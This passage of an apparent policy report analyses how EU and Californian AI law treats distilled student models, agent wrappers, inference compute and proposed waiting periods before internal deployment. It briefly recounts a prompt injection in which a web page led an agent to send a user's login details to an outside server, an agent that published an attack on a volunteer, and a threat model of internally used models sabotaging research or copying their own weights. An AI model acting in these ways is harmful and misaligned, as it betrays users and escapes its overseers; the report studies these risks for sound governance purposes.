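It works less well for the student in the example. The Commission defines a large pre-training run as the foundational run that uses a large amount of data to build a model's general capabilities. Training from random weights on 15 trillion tokens fits that description, so the student probably counts as a new model. The annex supports this reading, because it excludes the parent's training compute "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model", which implies that parent and student are sometimes different models.

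The April 2025 draft of the guidelines was clearer about what counts as a new model. Under that draft, a second large pre-training run by the same company produced a distinct model, as the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran explains in *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*. The draft also treated a developer's own changes as a new model if they used more than a third of the original training compute. According to Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025), the one-third rule now appears to apply only to companies that modify somebody else's model.

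The law firm DLA Piper, however, wrote in 2025 that anyone who distils or compresses a general-purpose model has to include the FLOP used to create the original. It was discussing the 10^23 FLOP threshold, which the student in the example passes even without the original's compute. Its reading matters for a tiny student with a billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, whose own training takes only 6 × 10^21 FLOP. The reading is sound for compressed copies, because they are made from the original's weights, but it is hard to reconcile with the annex for a student that learned only from text.

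The developer might have separate duties for the unreleased teacher, because the Commission's example of internal processes that are essential to a product could cover it. If the teacher generated a trillion tokens of a commercial student's training data, it is reasonable to call it essential, since the student would not exist in the same form without it. The developer could argue, however, that the process ended when training ended.

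California's law covers the teacher more fully than the student. The teacher was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, so a large frontier developer's duties for internal use apply to it, and the state may learn about it even though nobody outside the company can use it. The student took less than a twentieth of that compute, and the law requires no transparency report when the model is released to the public.

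### Classification by ability

Under the AI Act, training compute only creates a presumption of systemic risk. Article 51(1) also puts a general-purpose model in the systemic-risk class if its capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". If a distilled model meets that test, its provider has the full safety duties even if the model's total training compute is 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

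But the developer may not have to notify the Commission. Under the guidelines, only the amount of compute used to train a model, or to make a large modification to someone else's, currently triggers that duty. A developer could sincerely conclude that its student model falls just short of the best models, and the Commission would receive no notice that there was anything to check.

The comparison with "the most advanced models" is also hard to apply when the best model is secret. A student of an unreleased teacher could be the most capable model on the market and still be weaker than its teacher. The student qualifies if the Commission compares it with other products, but if the teacher counts as one of the "most advanced models", the developer could argue that the student does not match it. Comparing the student with other products makes more sense, because otherwise a company could lower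 its product's classification by keeping a stronger model unreleased.

The standard also rises over time, as the Commission acknowledges. A student model that equals the best models of 2025 might not qualify in 2027, even though it could do the same damage. The American testing framework has the same weakness.

The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It describes this power as a way to reach risky models below the compute threshold, so it suits distilled models well. However, the safety duties then begin only when the Commission informs the developer of its decision, while a developer that crosses the 10^25 threshold has them from that point, even if it doesn't report crossing it.

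Much depends on whether officials use their power to designate models, as it does with the American council that designates risky non-banks. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) says that distillation and other efficiency gains undermine the compute threshold, and that the Commission is short of resources. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note put a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities and moved work on the criteria for systemic risk down the list. The Commission may therefore change the threshold before it explains which abilities would lead it to classify a small model as a systemic risk.

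### How much ability a student gains

If students were much weaker than their teachers, it would be reasonable to ignore the teacher's training. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, gathered evidence that the gap can be small. They wrote before the Commission published its guidelines, and their examples come from older models:

- Orca, a model with 13 billion parameters that learned from OpenAI's GPT-4 and ChatGPT, used about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute.
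- TinyBERT was 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, a Google language model called BERT.
- MiniMA used a fiftieth of the compute of its teacher, a model with 7 billion parameters from Meta.

They also cover two related techniques. In *kickstarting*, a student learns from a teacher but may surpass it. In one study, a kickstarted student matched a model trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps. In *reincarnation*, developers reuse an earlier agent to train a new one by trial and error. This cut the compute needed to match the earlier agent by a factor of 10 to 15, but the compute needed to beat it by a factor of only 2 to 5.

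Pistillo and Villalobos infer from these results that a developer can reach a given level of ability with up to ten times less compute. Part of their argument is weak, because a student model ten times smaller than its teacher saves that much compute only if it is equally good, and its size alone doesn't establish that. In one set of experiments they plot, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving.

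The paper describes two ways to use this saving to stay under a threshold. A developer with a model just below the threshold could distil it into a better one that is also below it, instead of training a larger model that would exceed it. Or the developer could train an "incognito" teacher above the threshold, never launch it, and sell a student model that stays below. The paper notes that the second route depends on how carefully regulators check reported compute and whether they look for unreleased models.

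### Two proposed repairs

Pistillo and Villalobos first propose regulating any student whose teacher exceeds the threshold, even if the teacher is unreleased. This would immediately cover the student in the worked example. It would also cover a model small enough to run on a phone if a large model had written some of its training data, and full safety duties would be hard to justify for a model with so little capability. A company that used another developer's teacher through an API might not know how much compute went into training it.

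Their second proposal would lower the threshold tenfold for models made this way, to 10^24 FLOP in the EU and 10^25 in the United States. The student in the example would be well over the EU threshold. It would also exceed a threshold lowered by a factor of 2.5, to 4 × 10^24, but only because the compute the teacher used to generate text is added to the 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP of the student's own training.

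A lower threshold keeps the practical advantages of a numerical rule, and at the end of 2024 fewer than 40 organisations had trained a model above 10^24 FLOP. But regulators would have to decide how much distillation triggers it. In the example, one token in fifteen came from the teacher. If one in a thousand were enough, nearly every developer would face the lower threshold, since much of the text on the internet now comes from AI models. Pistillo and Villalobos also concede that distillation is cheap enough for the number of developers to grow quickly; a team of six made Orca, for example.

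A few months later, the Commission took a middle course by counting the compute used to generate the teacher's output but not the compute used to train the teacher. A developer can calculate this total from its own records, but the total doesn't reflect how good the teacher was. A trillion tokens from a mediocre teacher with 10^12 active parameters add as much as a trillion from an excellent one of the same size.

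### Safeguards in the copy

A distilled model can gain its teacher's skills without gaining its safeguards. Anthropic warns that models built by illicit distillation are "unlikely to retain" the safeguards that stop people from using AI to develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. This is a prediction, and its accuracy should depend on the distilled model's training data.

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and they run separate software that checks inputs and outputs. Distillation never transfers that software to the student model, although a developer can run the same checks on its own students. The student learns to refuse only if its training text includes refusals. A student trained on a trillion tokens of solved programming problems will see almost no refusals, while one trained on ordinary conversations will probably pick up some.

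A developer that distils its own model can add safety training afterwards, which takes little compute compared with pre-training. An outsider that copies the model can do the same but may have no reason to. In either case, tests of the teacher's refusals are poor evidence of how the student will behave. The student therefore needs its own tests, but under a compute threshold it is the model most likely to go untested.

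### Copying by outsiders

In 2026 American developers and officials accused Chinese companies of distilling American models without permission. Most of the published figures come from Anthropic, which counts *exchanges*, each a request and its answer.

| Date in 2026 | Who made the accusation | Companies accused | Scale alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts |
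| June | Anthropic, to US senators | Alibaba | Nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts |
| September | NSA, CISA and FBI | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI | Billions of tokens across millions of exchanges |
| September | Anthropic | Seven companies, including Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Xiaomi | 151 million exchanges in one operation attributed to Alibaba |

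The June figures cover April to June, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). The last row relies on ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of a news report. Anthropic's figures for Alibaba may overlap, so adding them together could double-count some activity.

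The NSA, CISA and FBI make the broadest claim in a joint advisory (2026), alleging that the six companies have copied from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies also call distillation the core of these companies' strategy. Supporting that claim requires evidence of how much the copying matters, which a count of exchanges does not provide. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures do not measure distillation's role in China's AI industry as a whole.

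China's commerce ministry replied that the American officials' accusations had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). In June, Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the state-run Global Times. The newspaper quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a widely used technique and the accusations an attempt to hold China back (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

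Anthropic and the agencies also say that distillation is legitimate in itself, so Tian's defence of the technique doesn't settle whether the companies used fake accounts. Anthropic has the account records and can count the exchanges better than anyone else, but it is accusing its competitors, and outsiders can't inspect the records.

Even if the figures are right, copying on this scale would add little to the compute counted toward a threshold. Suppose each of the 151 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, and the teacher was the size of the one in the worked example. The teacher would have generated about 3 × 10^11 tokens, using 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 6% of the European threshold. Sixteen million exchanges would add well under 1%. A few hundred billion well-chosen tokens could still be very valuable to a competitor.

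### Duties of the student's maker

Under the EU guidelines, a student model distilled by an outsider is never a later stage of the teacher model's lifecycle, because the lifecycle includes only work by the teacher's developer or on its behalf. The outsider has trained its own model on the teacher's output rather than modified the teacher, so it is an ordinary provider if it places the student on the EU market. Breaking the teacher's terms of service does not change the outsider's duties under the AI Act.

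If the student model is below the systemic-risk class, its maker has only the basic duties of a provider, but meeting them could still reveal the copying. The technical documentation must cover where the training data came from, so honest documentation would mention the teacher model. However, a company that used 25,000 fake accounts to copy the teacher has an obvious reason to omit it.

The open-source exemption removes the documentation duty if the maker publishes the student's weights under a suitable free licence. A maker can therefore give the public an open-weight student below 10^25 FLOP that has much of a closed model's ability, without providing documentation to the regulator, unless the student meets the capability test or the Commission designates it.

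If a distilled model's own training passes 10^25 FLOP, its maker has the full safety duties wherever the data came from. Otherwise the maker has to add the compute the teacher used to generate the data, but it doesn't know how many active parameters the teacher has. The annex requires only its best judgement. The AI Office could check the number of tokens against the records of the teacher's developer, if that developer noticed the copying and was willing to share them.

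The teacher model's developer has no duties for the student model, which it neither made nor supplied. If the teacher has systemic risk, its developer must protect it from theft, but a customer who trains on its answers doesn't take the weights. The developer can close the accounts of customers it finds doing this, but it can't recall answers it has already sent.

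## Agents built on someone else's model

Building an agent on another developer's model doesn't require training a new model, as distillation does. The company pays the developer for each request and writes an *agent wrapper*, software that gives the model tools and memory and lets it work in repeated steps.

Suppose a firm in Lisbon sells hospitals an agent that searches their networks for security flaws. The agent runs on a Canadian developer's model, which took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train and which the firm uses through an API. The agent may find flaws that the model could not find alone, but its training compute is the same as the model's.

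### What a wrapper adds

A language model takes in text and returns text. The wrapper turns this into a loop. It sends the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a network scanner. The model replies with a request to use one, the wrapper runs the tool and sends back the result, and the model chooses the next step. The model retains nothing between calls, so the wrapper also saves notes and includes them in later calls.

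*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) calls the use of outside tools the critical difference between an agent and a language model on its own. Tools also create dangers that a model limited to writing text to its user does not pose. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) describes an attacker who hid instructions in a web page. An agent that read the page for a user followed the instructions and sent the user's login details to an outside server.

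A wrapper can also make many attempts at once. If a model finds a certain software flaw in 2% of attempts, 100 independent attempts have an 87% chance of finding it at least once (1 − 0.98^100). Real attempts tend to repeat the same mistakes, so the true figure would be lower. The wrapper must then recognise which attempts succeeded, which is easy if the flaw crashes a program but harder for tasks such as writing a good legal argument.

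A wrapper's contribution is hard to measure because developers often improve the model at the same time. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic had its Claude model run an office vending machine in 2025. The first version lost money. A later version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but it had newer models as well as better tools and a second agent acting as chief executive. The same system then lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, where it gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish.

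OpenAI's tests after the Hugging Face breach were a cleaner comparison. They showed that ChatGPT's standard instructions and software could make a model far less likely to break into infrastructure. The tests measured what a model tends to do rather than the most it can do, but they suggest that a safety test of a model with one set of instructions and software is weak evidence of how it will behave with another.

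### The one-third test

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For the Canadian model, that threshold is 10^25 FLOP. The Lisbon firm's wrapper uses no training compute, so it would fall below the threshold even if the Commission lowered it to 1%.

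The Commission chose a fraction because training on the same extra data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one. It concedes that few modifications currently reach a third and describes the test as mainly forward-looking.

A company that fine-tunes a model (trains it further on specialised data) may not know how much compute the original training took. If it can't estimate the figure either, a fixed threshold applies: a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 for any other. This threshold can be lower than the usual one, so a customer can become a provider because the developer kept its compute secret. For the Canadian model, the threshold falls from 10^25 to about 3.3 × 10^24. For a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and without systemic risk, it falls from 3 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^22, which is ninety times lower.

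Pistillo and Villalobos proposed a lower fraction for the United States, which would count fine-tuning towards its threshold if it used more than 15% of the model's original compute. They estimate that fine-tuning raises a model's performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2%, once it uses 14.4% of the original compute. A 15% test in the EU would make more fine-tuners count as providers, but it still wouldn't cover wrappers.

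The Lisbon firm is the provider only of the agent, because it has not changed the model's weights and the guidelines treat building a model into a system separately from modifying the model. The Commission's reasoning could still support covering some wrappers. The one-third figure is only indicative, and one reason for the test is that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the model's systemic risk. The effect of an ingenious wrapper on that risk could be just as hard to foresee.

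### The duties that remain

The AI Act does not define an agent. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the rules for models and systems both apply to agents, though it calls the Commission's thinking on agents "only preliminary". The Commission can also consider tools and autonomy, among other factors, when deciding whether to designate an agent's underlying model as having systemic risk.

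If the Canadian model has systemic risk, its developer must consider how people will use it in agents. Gardhouse and Oueslati want the AI Office to explain what this duty requires when it is "foreseeable" that a model will be built into an agent. If a model writes good code, its developer can easily foresee that someone will use it in a security agent, but an agent that combines four companies' models with a custom scanner is much harder to foresee. They also point out that only model providers have to address deliberate misuse, while agent makers have general cybersecurity duties.

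The Lisbon firm's own duties depend mainly on what it intends the agent to do. The Act's strictest rules for lawful systems cover *high-risk* ones. These include certain safety components of regulated products, as well as systems for listed uses such as hiring, education and credit scoring. Nannini and colleagues sort agents into nine categories on this basis. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, but a customer-service agent normally isn't unless it is part of decisions about credit or insurance.

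The hospitals' security agent is probably not high-risk either, since finding flaws in software is not a listed use. An agent could be better at hacking than any other product in Europe and still come with fewer legal duties than one that sorts CVs. This makes sense for a law that protects people from unfair decisions, but it leaves the model's provider almost entirely responsible for managing the danger of hacking.

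Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes draft Commission guidance from May 2026 on general agents, which could be used for hiring or for booking flights. An agent counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not exclude high-risk uses. The provider can avoid this by clearly excluding those uses in its instructions and sales material. If a customer then uses the agent to choose between job applicants, the provider's duties can pass to the customer.

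New agents have had to meet transparency duties since 2 August 2026, whether or not they are high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a firm that sells an agent under its own name is the provider, so the Lisbon firm can't leave these duties to the Canadian developer. Its agent must tell the people it deals with that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. If the firm can't predict whether the agent will contact people, it must design the agent to make these disclosures wherever contact is reasonably likely.

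In February 2026, an agent using a program called OpenClaw published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its software contribution. Disclosure could have told the volunteer who was responsible, though it would not have prevented the attack. The disclosure rule also excludes exchanges between machines when the output isn't meant for people, so an agent that quietly breaks into a server would not have to notify anyone.

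### The 2026 amendments and the question of supervision

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, shortly before most of its high-risk duties were due to begin. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for systems covered by product-safety law, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. An agent that ranks job applicants must already disclose that it is an AI, but its maker has more than a year before the high-risk duties apply.

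Some agents may escape those duties for longer. A firm that puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling it without meeting them, as long as its design does not change significantly. An agent that reaches its model through an API may change often, because the developer can replace the model. Firms and regulators are likely to disagree about whether a new model counts as a significant change if the software around it stays the same.

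The amendments also changed who supervises agents. The AI Office already supervised general-purpose models. It now has exclusive authority over most systems that a company builds on its own model or on one from the same corporate group, and over systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. National authorities supervise the rest.

| Who makes the agent | Who supervises the model | Who supervises the agent |
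|---|---|---|
| The Canadian developer | AI Office | AI Office |
| A subsidiary of the Canadian developer | AI Office | AI Office |
| The independent firm in Lisbon | AI Office | Portuguese authority |
| The independent firm, as part of a very large online platform | AI Office | AI Office |

The first two rows have exceptions. National authorities remain responsible for agents related to products covered by EU safety law, agents for critical infrastructure or the courts, and some agents provided by banks, police or border authorities.

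If the Canadian developer bought the Lisbon firm, supervision of the agent would move to the AI Office even if nobody changed its code. The duties would be the same, but the Portuguese authority would no longer enforce them. If that authority was worried about the agent, it could ask the AI Office to act, and the AI Office would have four months to reply.

The split is understandable, since the AI Office already knows the large developers and could hardly inspect every booking assistant in Europe with a staff that critics consider too small. But an agent's behaviour depends on both the model and the wrapper. If the Lisbon firm's agent began to damage hospital systems, the Portuguese authority could examine the agent but would have no power over the model's provider. The AI Office, which could question the provider, would not be in charge of the agent. Gardhouse and colleagues expect this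 division to complicate jurisdiction and possibly delay intervention.

### Updating the model report

The rule on updating model reports in the EU code of practice covers material changes caused by new tools or by using more computation to answer. If the Canadian developer added a network scanner to its own service, it would have to consider whether the old report was still valid.

The developer may not know that the Lisbon firm has added one. API requests usually describe the tools the model can call, so the developer could learn something by examining them, but it would not see the code that decides which request to send next or what the agent does with the answers. A wrapper can also divide its work among several developers' models, giving each a small part that looks harmless. If the firm had downloaded an open-weight model instead, the developer might not know that the agent existed.

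Closer monitoring could reduce this problem. *Beyond Training* examines 20 ways to monitor, verify or control how people use models, and finds that major providers already use the basic technology for 15 of them commercially. But the technology is only ready for use when the company running the model cooperates and the user has limited skill. Inspecting every request also intrudes on privacy, which would matter to hospitals whose agents handle patients' records.

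The developer can still test its model with good wrappers before release, which gives it some idea of what customers might achieve without having to watch them. But outsiders may later build a better wrapper, and the developer can't update its report until it learns about the improvement.

### More computation at the time of use

Inference compute is the computation a model uses while answering. *Beyond Training* found no duty attached to it in the EU AI Act, the revoked US executive order or a non-statutory British code of practice for frontier AI. Only the AI Act is binding law in force, so the finding is narrower than it sounds. The EU also takes tools and inference compute into account outside its threshold, through its power to designate models and the rule on updating reports in its own code of practice.

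Pistillo and Villalobos estimated the amount of training compute that extra inference can replace. They started from *compute-optimal* inference, roughly the amount that uses computing power most efficiently overall.

| Increase in inference compute | Equivalent saving in training compute |
|---|---|
| 100 to 1,000 times, for most abilities | About 100 times |
| 100,000 to 1 million times, for mathematics and coding | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

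By the first estimate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could match one trained with 10^26. The larger model is at ten times the EU threshold, and the smaller one is at a tenth of it. The estimates are rough and come from pre-2025 experiments designed for other purposes. The substitution also works only within limits, since asking a model the same question a thousand times won't help if it never produces a correct answer.

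The method suits someone with a few valuable targets better than it suits a mass-market service. If the smaller model has 30 billion active parameters and normally writes 2,000 tokens per answer, each answer takes about 1.2 × 10^14 FLOP. A wrapper that uses a thousand times as much spends 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP per question. At that rate, the extra computation would exceed the 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP saved in training after about 800 million questions. A group trying to break into a dozen hospitals would never ask that many, though a popular chatbot could reach that number quickly.

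Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that the EU and the United States account for inference when they calculate thresholds. A developer can record its model's training compute, but inference compute depends on the user. The Canadian developer might test its model with ten attempts per question, and the Lisbon firm might make ten thousand. A threshold that included inference would have to either assume a standard amount, which some wrappers would exceed, or measure each customer's use.

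### California's attempt to cover combinations

California's legislature tried to cover wrappers explicitly in SB 1047, an AI safety bill that it passed in 2024 and Governor Newsom vetoed that September. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of more than $100 million. It also covered their derivatives, which included unmodified copies, lightly fine-tuned copies and "a copy of a covered model that has been combined with other software". The original developer's safeguards would have had to address derivatives as well as the model itself.

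Under the bill, fine-tuning created a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. For an original trained with 10^26 FLOP, that compute threshold is 30% of the original training compute, close to the EU's threshold of one third. The Canadian model would have been too small for the bill to cover. If it had taken 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, a wrapper that ran on a downloaded copy would have created a derivative without any further training.

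It is less clear whether SB 1047 would have treated an agent that used the model through an API as a derivative. The Lisbon firm has no copy of the model, but one could argue that it has combined the Canadian developer's copy with other software over a network. Users of copyleft software had a similar argument about web services, and the Free Software Foundation settled it by writing explicit terms. SB 1047 never became law, so no court had to decide.

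The clause put responsibility on a company with the money and expertise to test its model in many wrappers. It would have been harder on developers that publish their weights, because they can't stop strangers from adding tools to their own copies. In his veto message, Newsom focused instead on whether a rule should depend on cost and computation or on a system's actual risks.

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, mentions combining a model with other software only in its definition of deployment. The developer might have to publish a transparency report when it gives the Lisbon firm access for that purpose, but the firm's later work on its wrapper would not require another.

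### Whether existing law is enough

Many lawyers would object that agents are already heavily regulated. Steptoe's *AI Agents Navigating Emerging Risks and Compliance Challenges Under EU Law* lists the AI Act, data protection law and the EU's cybersecurity rules, and says other regimes may apply. Nannini and colleagues also include the rules for online platforms and the revised Product Liability Directive. They advise an agent's maker to start by listing everything the agent does, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects, because these facts determine which laws apply.

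For many agents this is a convincing answer. An agent that leaks patients' records can breach data protection law regardless of who trained the model, and an agent that writes code for a connected device can trigger the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. In some cases the rules may even require more than anyone can deliver. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the AI Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways its maker can't trace.

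These laws are less suited to an agent that is dangerous mainly because it is capable. Data protection law limits what the Lisbon firm does with hospital records, and cybersecurity rules can require it to secure its own product. Liability law can compensate some victims after an attack and gives the firm a reason to be careful. But the firm can comply with all these laws without measuring how much better its wrapper has made the Canadian model at breaking into computers.

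Requiring that measurement from everyone would be expensive. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cites Epoch AI's count of at least 201 models above the EU's 10^23 FLOP line, and another 126 that might be above it. But anyone with an API account can write a wrapper, so a similar duty for agents could apply to many thousands of small firms. Most EU companies are small or medium-sized, and the 2026 amendments were partly meant to reduce their paperwork. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* lists simpler documentation and lower penalties among the relief for smaller businesses.

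There is also a case for concentrating duties on the model's developer. *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, a talk about a report by the non-profit The Future Society, argues that model providers bear particular responsibility because of their expertise and resources. *Beyond Training* cites a similar argument that governments should try voluntary guidance and duties for model developers before regulating the firms that build on models.

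That order makes sense for a dental practice's booking assistant, which adds a calendar to a model its developer has already tested. It is harder to defend for the hospitals' security agent, because the Lisbon firm knows better than the Canadian developer how well the agent finds flaws, and an attacker could use the same software to find them first.

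## Ways to write a rule that survives a change in delivery

Legislators can't list every future way of delivering a model, but they can choose wording that depends less on such a list. A law can define supply by what customers can do, start its duties earlier, or apply to the developer as a whole. It can also disregard arrangements made to avoid it, let a regulator add what the definition missed, or come up for review on a fixed date.

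One case can test all six choices. A developer finishes training a large model on 1 February 2027, after using 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Its researchers use the model to write code and plan experiments. In May the developer distils it into a student model whose total training compute, as the EU counts it, is 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP. In September it starts selling an agent built on the student. Suppose a law requires a safety report whenever a developer supplies a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer would not have to file one, because no customer uses the large model and the student is under the threshold.

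A rule can also cover too much. A frontier safety law should place few duties on a six-person firm that sells a booking agent to dentists, or on a university group that deliberately trains flaws into small models.

### Rules, standards and new technology

A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a *rule*, while a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a *standard*. *Rules versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes them by when someone works out what the law requires. Legislators do most of that work in advance for a rule, which makes it harder to write, whereas a standard leaves drivers, their lawyers and eventually a court to do it case by case. Rules are therefore more efficient for conduct that is common and varies little, and standards for conduct that is rare or varied.

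Few companies train frontier models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number in the United States at five to ten. On Kaplow's reasoning, that is few enough for a regulator to judge each one against a standard such as "capabilities that match the most advanced models". But thousands of firms may build agents, and the dentists' supplier would probably prefer a crude rule to a subtle standard that it needs a lawyer to interpret.

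New technology can also make a rule out of date. In *Recurring Dilemmas*, Lyria Bennett Moses (2007) sorted the legal problems that new technology creates into four kinds. The technology may need a law of its own, it may be unclear how existing law applies, existing law may cover too much or too little, or existing law may have become obsolete. A duty to test a model before publishing its weights covers too little if a model offered only through an API poses the same danger.

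Roger Brownsword (2008), in *Rights, Regulation and the Technological Revolution*, distinguished two ways a law can stop fitting a technology. Either only the wording no longer fits, or the technology also makes people doubt or dispute what the law should achieve. Better drafting can fix the wording, but it can't settle a dispute about aims. When the Free Software Foundation tried to extend the GPL to network services, it knew how to write the clause but couldn't get its users to agree that they wanted one.

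### Defining supply by function

A functional definition is based on what the customer can do, regardless of what they receive. Examples are the AI Act's phrase "for distribution or use" and the AGPL's offer of source code to remote users.

Finance has a more developed version. Thiemann and Tröger (2020), in *The Case for a Normatively Charged Approach to Regulating Shadow Banking*, propose that supervisors facing a new financial structure should work out who would bear its losses in a rare but severe crisis. If a bank would, they should apply the rules for a bank that holds the same risk directly. Under this rule, a bank that gave a conduit a liquidity guarantee would have needed as much capital as if it had kept the loans, so it would have had no regulatory reason to set up the conduit. Supervisors wouldn't have to decide whether the structure was good for society, and banks could still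 use it if it had other advantages.

This definition is attractive for AI because it could last. A law might apply to anyone who supplies, by any means, a substantial part of a covered model's capabilities. Such a law would cover the September sale of the agent, and probably whatever products replace agents by 2030.

But someone has to decide what a "substantial part" is. If the student can do 80% of the hacking tasks the large model can, the developer and the regulator could reasonably disagree about whether that is enough. No document shows how much ability passed from the teacher to the student, whereas in finance a contract usually shows who has to pay if the loans go bad.

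The definition would also miss the research, because the developer supplies nothing to anyone between February and September. If the dentists' booking agent runs on a frontier model, the firm that sells it is also supplying part of that model's capabilities. That firm might have to write a safety report for its booking software unless the law exempted firms that add little to a model.

### Starting the duty at training or first internal use

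A law's duties could instead begin when training passes a threshold, or when staff first use the model for real work. A test just before release comes too late to prevent harm during development or internal use. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, argues for acting earlier because, before launch, someone could steal a model or its developer's technical secrets, employees could secretly misuse it, and a model used internally could sabotage research or copy its own weights elsewhere.

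The Hugging Face breach supports the argument. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), tests of the model's final version could not have caught it, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

If the trigger were 10^26 FLOP, the developer in the test case would have duties from about halfway through its training run, so the law would cover the large model throughout its use in research. The law would still not cover the student or the agent unless it also counted the teacher's compute. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) supports counting the compute of teacher models used for distillation, and doing so would put the student well above the threshold.

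A training trigger needlessly burdens a developer whose expensive model turns out to be mediocre. The university group falls below the threshold for now, but if the threshold stays fixed, it will cover more and more ordinary models as chips get cheaper.

Enforcement is harder too, because a training run is much less visible than a launch. Koonin (2026), a physicist at the Hoover Institution, argues that regulating the use of AI within a country is broadly feasible, but that rules on its development differ from earlier controls on technology with both civilian and military uses because compliance is hard to verify.

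### Waiting periods before internal use

In November 2026 several people proposed requiring developers to wait before using a new model themselves. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the most detailed version. The developer would file a *hash* of each *checkpoint* (a copy of the model's weights saved during training) with an auditor. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if even one weight changes. For a fixed number of days after filing, staff could use that checkpoint only for safety testing.

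The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems in more capable models, such as those that involve many copies working together, take longer to appear. The developer could keep training the same weights during the wait. annawang considered blocking further training as well, but thought developers would then submit fewer checkpoints for testing.

The proposal covers a family of models once any checkpoint in it is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. A minimum capability level exempts harmless models, including the university group's. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early, for example to stop a model that was already causing damage.

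Anthropic announced on 30 November that it will experiment with a two-week delay before using frontier models to train future ones, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) also reports the two-week period. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, also called for legislation that includes "speed limits" on AI systems that improve themselves.

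Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, reports that Amodei suggested a legal wait of 60 to 90 days at first. Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, would also require the developer to offer the model to the public during the wait. The table shows when the developer in the test case could start using its large model for research under each version, if the wait began on 1 February.

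| Version | Wait | What the developer may not do meanwhile | Research could begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's experiment | 14 days | Use the model to improve future models | 15 February |
| annawang | 10 days, perhaps rising to 90 | Use the checkpoint for anything but safety testing | 11 February, or 2 May with the longest wait |
| Amodei's suggested law | 60 to 90 days at first | Use the model to help develop a more capable one | 2 April to 2 May |
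| Patel | 90 days on public release | Use the model to build its successor | 2 May, if the release is on 1 February |

Anthropic's 14-day wait would have made a modest difference to Mythos Preview. An early version was available internally from 24 February 2026, so the company could have started using it for research on 10 March, four weeks before the public announcement. The wait is voluntary, and Anthropic can end the experiment at any time, though the outside evaluators who now have employee-like access to its models may notice if it does.

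Filing hashes would make a legal wait easier to check. An auditor who later inspected the model that researchers were using could compute its hash and confirm the filing date, without having kept a copy of the weights. But the auditor could learn nothing from the hash about a checkpoint that the developer never filed. Each time the developer retrained the model, it would also have to file a new hash and start a new wait, which could be burdensome for a company that retrains every week.

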